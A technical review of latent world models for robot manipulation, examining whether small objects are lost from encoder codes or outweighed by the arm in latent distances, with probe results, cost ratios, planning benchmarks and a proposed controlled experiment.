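| The object's position is | Linear probe | Arm-to-object cost ratio |
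|---|---|---|
| missing from the code | Fails, as does a nonlinear probe | Extremely large or undefined |
| present but outweighed | Succeeds | Well above 1 |
| present and balanced | Succeeds | Near 1 or below |

If a robot with a balanced code still ignores the object, the cause lies elsewhere, for example in how it explores.

Neither measurement can replace the other, because a probe, unlike a plain distance, can multiply a tiny variation by a large number. In the linear example with $s = 1.4$, moving the puck changes the squared latent distance by 0.27, while moving the arm changes it by 3.89, almost 15 times as much. A probe can still tell the puck's two positions apart perfectly.

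The ratio also depends on how far the researchers move the arm and the object. Even if a squared distance weighted both equally, moving the arm 5 cm and the object 2.5 cm would give a ratio of about 4.

### Finding small objects in Atari games

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) made an early large comparison of this kind in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They chose 22 Atari games because the console's memory records where things are on the screen. They labelled 308 quantities, 27 of which were coordinates of small objects such as balls and missiles. They then trained several encoders on frames from a random player. All the encoders used the same basic network and produced 256 numbers per frame.

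For each quantity, a linear probe had to pick the exact value out of 256 possibilities. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong answers and missed cases:

| Encoder | Small objects | Player's character | Other objects | Score, clock and lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Untrained network | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
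| VAE | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Predicts the next frame's pixels | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| CPC (contrastive) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| ST-DIM (contrastive, by image patch) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Trained on the labels | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The VAE was no better at locating small objects than a network with random weights. Anand and colleagues suggest that models trained to reproduce every pixel are penalized little for getting a small object's few pixels wrong. The VAE did worse on small objects, where it reached 27% of the label-trained network's score, than on the player's character, where it reached 40%. ST-DIM, the researchers' own method, reached 77% and 72%. The pattern was similar on frames from a skilled player, where the VAE scored 0.14 on small objects and ST-DIM scored 0.41.

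But this VAE did poorly on more than small objects. In Freeway, whose labels include no small objects, it scored 0.01, the same as guessing, while the untrained network scored 0.50. A complete collapse of the code would produce that result. The next-frame prediction model also learns from pixel errors, but without the VAE's information penalty, and it did much better than the VAE in every category. Under the linear theory, the penalty would explain the difference, although predicting the next frame may also have led the encoder to capture more about moving objects.

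These scores suggest that a reconstruction-trained code can lose a small object. They don't rule out that the code kept the object's rough position, because an estimate off by a single pixel counted as wrong. Anand and colleagues also didn't measure distances, so their study can't show how much weight an object had in the distance when the code did contain it.

In the game Boxing, a contrastive encoder can identify almost any frame by recording the on-screen clock, so it may neglect the boxers. CPC scored 0.79 on the clock but at most 0.19 on the boxers' coordinates, where the next-frame model scored 0.42 to 0.54. ST-DIM avoided most of this problem by also matching small patches, many of which don't show the clock.

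Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling feature extraction from policy learning*, tested an autoencoder on a scene closer to the arm and puck, with a simulated mobile robot and a randomly placed target. For each coordinate, they found the single dimension of the code that correlated with it most strongly. These correlations were 0.50 and 0.54 for the robot's two coordinates but only 0.20 and 0.25 for the target's. An untrained network did better on the target, with 0.50 and 0.42.

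The autoencoder's code very likely still contained the target's rough position, even though these figures suggest that it was nearly lost. A policy given this code earned an average reward of 230, which would be hard to do without that information. A policy given the true positions earned 244, and one given the untrained network's features earned 202. The autoencoder had probably spread the target's position over many of the code's 200 dimensions. Raffin and colleagues noticed that changing one dimension could move both the robot and the target in the reconstructed image. A probe for the target therefore has to read the whole code rather than a single dimension.

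### Moving the arm and the object separately

*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, by Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, reports both a probe and a cost ratio for robot scenes from Meta-World tasks. In ordinary recordings, the arm and the object often move together, which makes it hard to separate their effects on the distance. Sakib and colleagues therefore placed the hand and the object independently, calculating the joint angles that would put the hand at a chosen point. They did this in 30 arrangements for each of eleven tasks, nine of which involve moving an object.

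They divided the distance caused by shifting only the hand 5 cm by the distance caused by leaving only the object off target by the task's success threshold. A ratio above 1 means that the distance penalises a small hand error more than it penalises an unfinished task. For the features used by JEPA-WM, a published world-model planner, the median ratio ranged from 2.6 to 14 across the nine object tasks. Other ways of representing the image gave similar results:

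| Image representation | Training | Cost ratio on the nine object tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | None | 6.3 to 35 |
| DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 | Matching views of an image, matching images to text, and predicting features of hidden video | Roughly 2 to 14 |
| CLIP | Matching images to text | 1.0 on sliding a plate, 1.9 to 16 on the other eight |

Success thresholds differ between tasks, so some of the spread may come from how far the object was displaced. But the comparison uses the errors that matter to a planner, and the hand outweighs the object in almost every case. The learned features reduced the imbalance of raw pixels by a factor of two or three but didn't remove it.

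The object was still in the code. JEPA-WM uses DINOv2's features for 256 patches of the image, and a linear probe on those features located the object with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold. In real start and goal images, patches showing the robot covered about half of the picture but contributed 72% to 79% of the squared distance. The object and the background contributed the rest. A successful probe and a ratio well above 1 are the results expected if the object is outweighed in the distance.

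Sakib and colleagues then tested the distance in planning. To rule out errors in the world model, they ran every candidate plan in a copy of the simulator and encoded only the final image. When the planner minimized the distance to the final goal image, it solved none of 72 episodes across six object tasks. It succeeded in 96% of episodes on a control task that required only reaching around a wall, where success depends only on matching the arm to the goal image.

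The same mismatch appears in Push-T, where a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block. The code came from LeWorldModel, which trains its encoder without reconstruction. A linear probe recovered the block's position with an $R^2$ of 0.98 and its angle with 0.92. But when pairs of states were compared, the one with the smaller latent distance to the goal had the block closer to its goal only 54% of the time, barely above chance.

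A good probe score is a poor guide to whether a planner will succeed. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four models on Push-T. Probes recovered the state of the scene almost equally well from their codes, with an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90, but the models' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. A fifth model, whose code had collapsed and lost this information, had an $R^2$ of −6.14 and succeeded 2% of the time.

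### Changing the cost or the target

If the DINOv2 features contain the object, a better distance should be able to use them. Sakib and colleagues tested several replacements on the six object tasks without changing the encoder:

| What the planner tried to minimise | Average success on object tasks |
|---|---|
| Distance to the final goal image | 0% |
| TEMPO, a learned temporal distance | 0% |
| A cost learned from true state labels | 11% |
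| A learned progress measure, one round of training | 56% |
| The same measure, two rounds | 68% |
| Distance to a demonstration frame 20 steps ahead | 90% |

TEMPO failed completely because the arm's travel time still dominated its estimates. LEXA's temporal distance did work with blocks, perhaps because its achiever kept practising and supplying new examples of moving them.

The progress measure estimates the distance from the hand to the object before contact, and from the object to its target after contact. This closely resembles the hand-designed reward that goal images were supposed to replace. The measure also had to learn from states the planner had visited. A second round of this training raised average success but lowered success at opening a drawer from 83% to 25%.

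Its 68% success rate shows that a new cost can use information about an object that plain distance neglects, but that result relied on the exact simulator. With the learned world model instead, success fell back almost to zero because the predicted codes didn't capture the fine details of contact.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reports a milder version of this problem in navigation. With one set of published weights, a learned temporal distance made errors 74% larger on predicted codes than on codes of real images. Including predicted codes in its training cut that gap to 11%, but planning with it still reached only 34% of distant goals, compared with 70% when planning used distances between linearly decoded positions. A replacement cost function therefore has to work on predicted codes, since those are what the planner scores.

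The best result came from changing the target and keeping the original distance. At each point, the planner aimed for the frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode. It solved 65 of the 72 episodes: 59 of 60 across five tasks and 6 of 12 on the sixth, pushing.

### Why a nearby arm pose brings the object along

The original distance still gives the arm most of the weight in these tests. It succeeds because the arm's pose along a recorded push largely determines where the object goes.

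Suppose a demonstration shows the hand moving behind a puck, pushing it 10 cm to the left and then withdrawing to the right. A planner that aims for the last image can move the hand straight to the right and never touch the puck. If it instead aims for a frame a few steps ahead, it first moves the hand behind the puck and then a little farther left, and taking the direct route to that second pose pushes the puck. The planner only has to match the arm's pose, and contact moves the puck as it did in the recording.

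The target therefore has to be near enough that the direct route repeats the recorded motion, and the recording has to include the push itself. Graph Anchors, the method that gives the study its title, finds such targets automatically:

1. The program encodes every fifth frame of the world model's training recordings and links consecutive frames.
2. It also links frames with very similar codes, usually from different recordings.
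3. It finds the shortest route through these links from the current image to the goal image.
4. It aims for a frame a few moves ahead on that route and scores each plan by how close it comes to that frame at any point, so the robot needn't stop there.
5. After acting, it finds a new target from the new camera image.

Jumps between recordings can make the method fail for objects. In Push-T, a typical jump moved the block 22 pixels without a push. Moving the pusher to its pose after the jump leaves the block where it was. Sakib and colleagues therefore counted each jump as three recorded moves.

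On Push-T goals 150 steps away, LeWorldModel's ordinary planner succeeded 5% of the time. Aiming three moves ahead raised this to 30%, and adding the penalty on jumps raised it to 72%. The target was equally close in the last two cases, so the gain from 30% to 72% came from staying on recorded pushes.

Nearby targets also help for a reason unrelated to the arm's weight in the latent distance. When the goal is far away, that distance often stops distinguishing good moves from bad ones. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) demonstrated this without an image encoder. The experiment gave a planner the real simulator and the true positions of the hand and objects, but let it look only five steps ahead. Success fell from 92% to 41% when the target was twenty steps away instead of five. Some of the improvement from 0 to 65 episodes on Meta-World could therefore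 come from having a closer target, regardless of the arm's weight.

The demonstrations in the Meta-World test also came from the same episodes that the robot had to solve, so the 90% is an upper limit on what a deployed robot could expect. Graph Anchors doesn't need demonstrations like these, but it needs recordings that cover the route. It helped less with grasping. In a cube-moving task with goals 150 steps away, it succeeded 39% of the time, and in 15 of 40 failed attempts with an earlier setting, the robot never touched the cube. If the gripper closes slightly off the cube, the arm can follow the recorded poses perfectly without lifting it.

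### Is reconstruction to blame?

The arm outweighed the object in nearly every test of raw pixels, DINOv2, SigLIP, CLIP and V-JEPA 2. None of these is trained to reconstruct pixels, so reconstruction can't be the only cause. Replacing a reconstruction-trained encoder with one of them could still leave the arm dominant.

The results don't show what happens in a small VAE like RIG's. DINOv2 has a separate feature vector for each patch of the image. A small object keeps its own patch, which helps a probe find it. But a large arm changes many more patches, and a distance summed over patches includes all of those changes. According to the linear theory, a VAE can drop a small object altogether, but it also limits how much each of the arm's dimensions contributes to the distance. A small VAE could therefore do worse than DINOv2 on the probe and better on the cost ratio.

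VideoMAEv2 is a somewhat closer case because it learns from pixels. According to *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), most patches of a video are hidden during training, an encoder and decoder rebuild the missing pixels, and only the encoder is kept. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) gave four frozen video encoders the same kind of predictor and planner in a simulated manipulation environment. VideoMAEv2 failed most episodes, while both V-JEPA models succeeded in nearly all. VideoPrism, which is trained partly by contrastive learning, also failed most episodes.

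VideoMAEv2 could fail because its code has lost the object, because the object is present but outweighed in the distance, or because changes in the code are hard to predict. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* compares VideoMAEv2 with four other encoders on Meta-World, with mixed results. With five-step plans, VideoMAEv2 ranked expert actions reliably only for targets up to five steps away, as did V-JEPA 2 and VideoPrism, which don't reconstruct pixels. DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2.1 did so for targets up to ten steps away. When the alternatives were slightly altered versions of the expert's actions, VideoMAEv2 ranked third of five, ahead of DINOv2. It had the lowest success rate of the three encoders used to control the simulated robot.

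Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar attribute such differences to each encoder as a whole, because the encoders differ in training data and feature format as well as loss. They report no arm-to-object cost ratio, so we can't tell from these tests whether VideoMAEv2 gives the arm more weight relative to the object than the other encoders do.

Encoders trained to reconstruct pixels also differ greatly in what they encode. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (Yeom, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probed frozen features for the action a robot had taken between two frames. An earlier version of VideoMAE reached an $R^2$ of 0.46, slightly above V-JEPA 2's 0.40. Two image autoencoders, whose codes allow much sharper reconstructions, scored −0.55 and −0.36. The probe averaged features over the whole image, which may have hurt the autoencoders by discarding where things were. Predicting actions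 also mostly requires tracking the arm, so these scores are weak evidence of how well each encoder represents the object.

### The experiment that would decide it

None of these studies varies only the training loss and then measures everything the dispute turns on. Two come closest:

| Study | Same training data and basic network for each loss? | Pixel-trained encoder? | Probe for the object? | Cost ratio? | Success at reaching goals? |
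|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sakib and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) provide a partial template for such an experiment. They trained robot world models on one dataset under a fixed protocol, using six different encoders, and found that encoders trained to capture meaning supported control better than those trained to reconstruct pixels. But the encoders came from different sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their training losses.

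An experiment could test whether the puck is missing from the code or outweighed in the distance by training several encoders on the same images of an arm and a puck, with the puck's position independent of the arm's. The encoders would have the same network and code length and differ only in their loss: plain reconstruction, weighted reconstruction, a contrastive loss, or feature prediction. The researchers would repeat the training with smaller and smaller pucks, and with several values of $\beta$ for the VAE. For each encoder, they would report the probe's accuracy, the ratio of the goal distances produced by equal displacements of the arm and the puck, and how often the puck reached its target.

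The linear example suggests what to look for. The table keeps the arm at 400 pixels and $s = 1$, and gives ratios of squared distances:

| Puck's area in pixels | Cost ratio in raw pixels | Cost ratio in the code | Can a probe locate the puck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 8.3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 24 | 17 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 33 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 9 | 44 | 8.8 | Yes |
| 8 | 50 | No finite ratio | No |

In raw pixels, the ratio doubles each time the puck's area halves. In the code, it stays low until the puck is close to the threshold, then rises steeply just before the probe fails. If a real VAE behaved this way, the arm would badly outweigh the puck only within a narrow range of puck sizes. Larger pucks would be fairly balanced against the arm, and smaller ones would be missing from the code. That would favour changing the encoder's training. If the ratio instead rose steadily while the probe kept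 working, as it could if the arm occupied many dimensions, changing the distance or the target would be the better remedy.

The tests of success would need goal images with the hand far from the puck, as in ROLL's hurdle tasks, so that matching the arm's position couldn't move the puck to its goal by accident. Planning in an exact simulator would rule out prediction errors, and using targets within the planner's reach would avoid failures caused by goals being too far away. Each encoder should also run twice, once with plain Euclidean distance and once with every dimension divided by the spread of its mean code, to show whether rescaling alone is enough.
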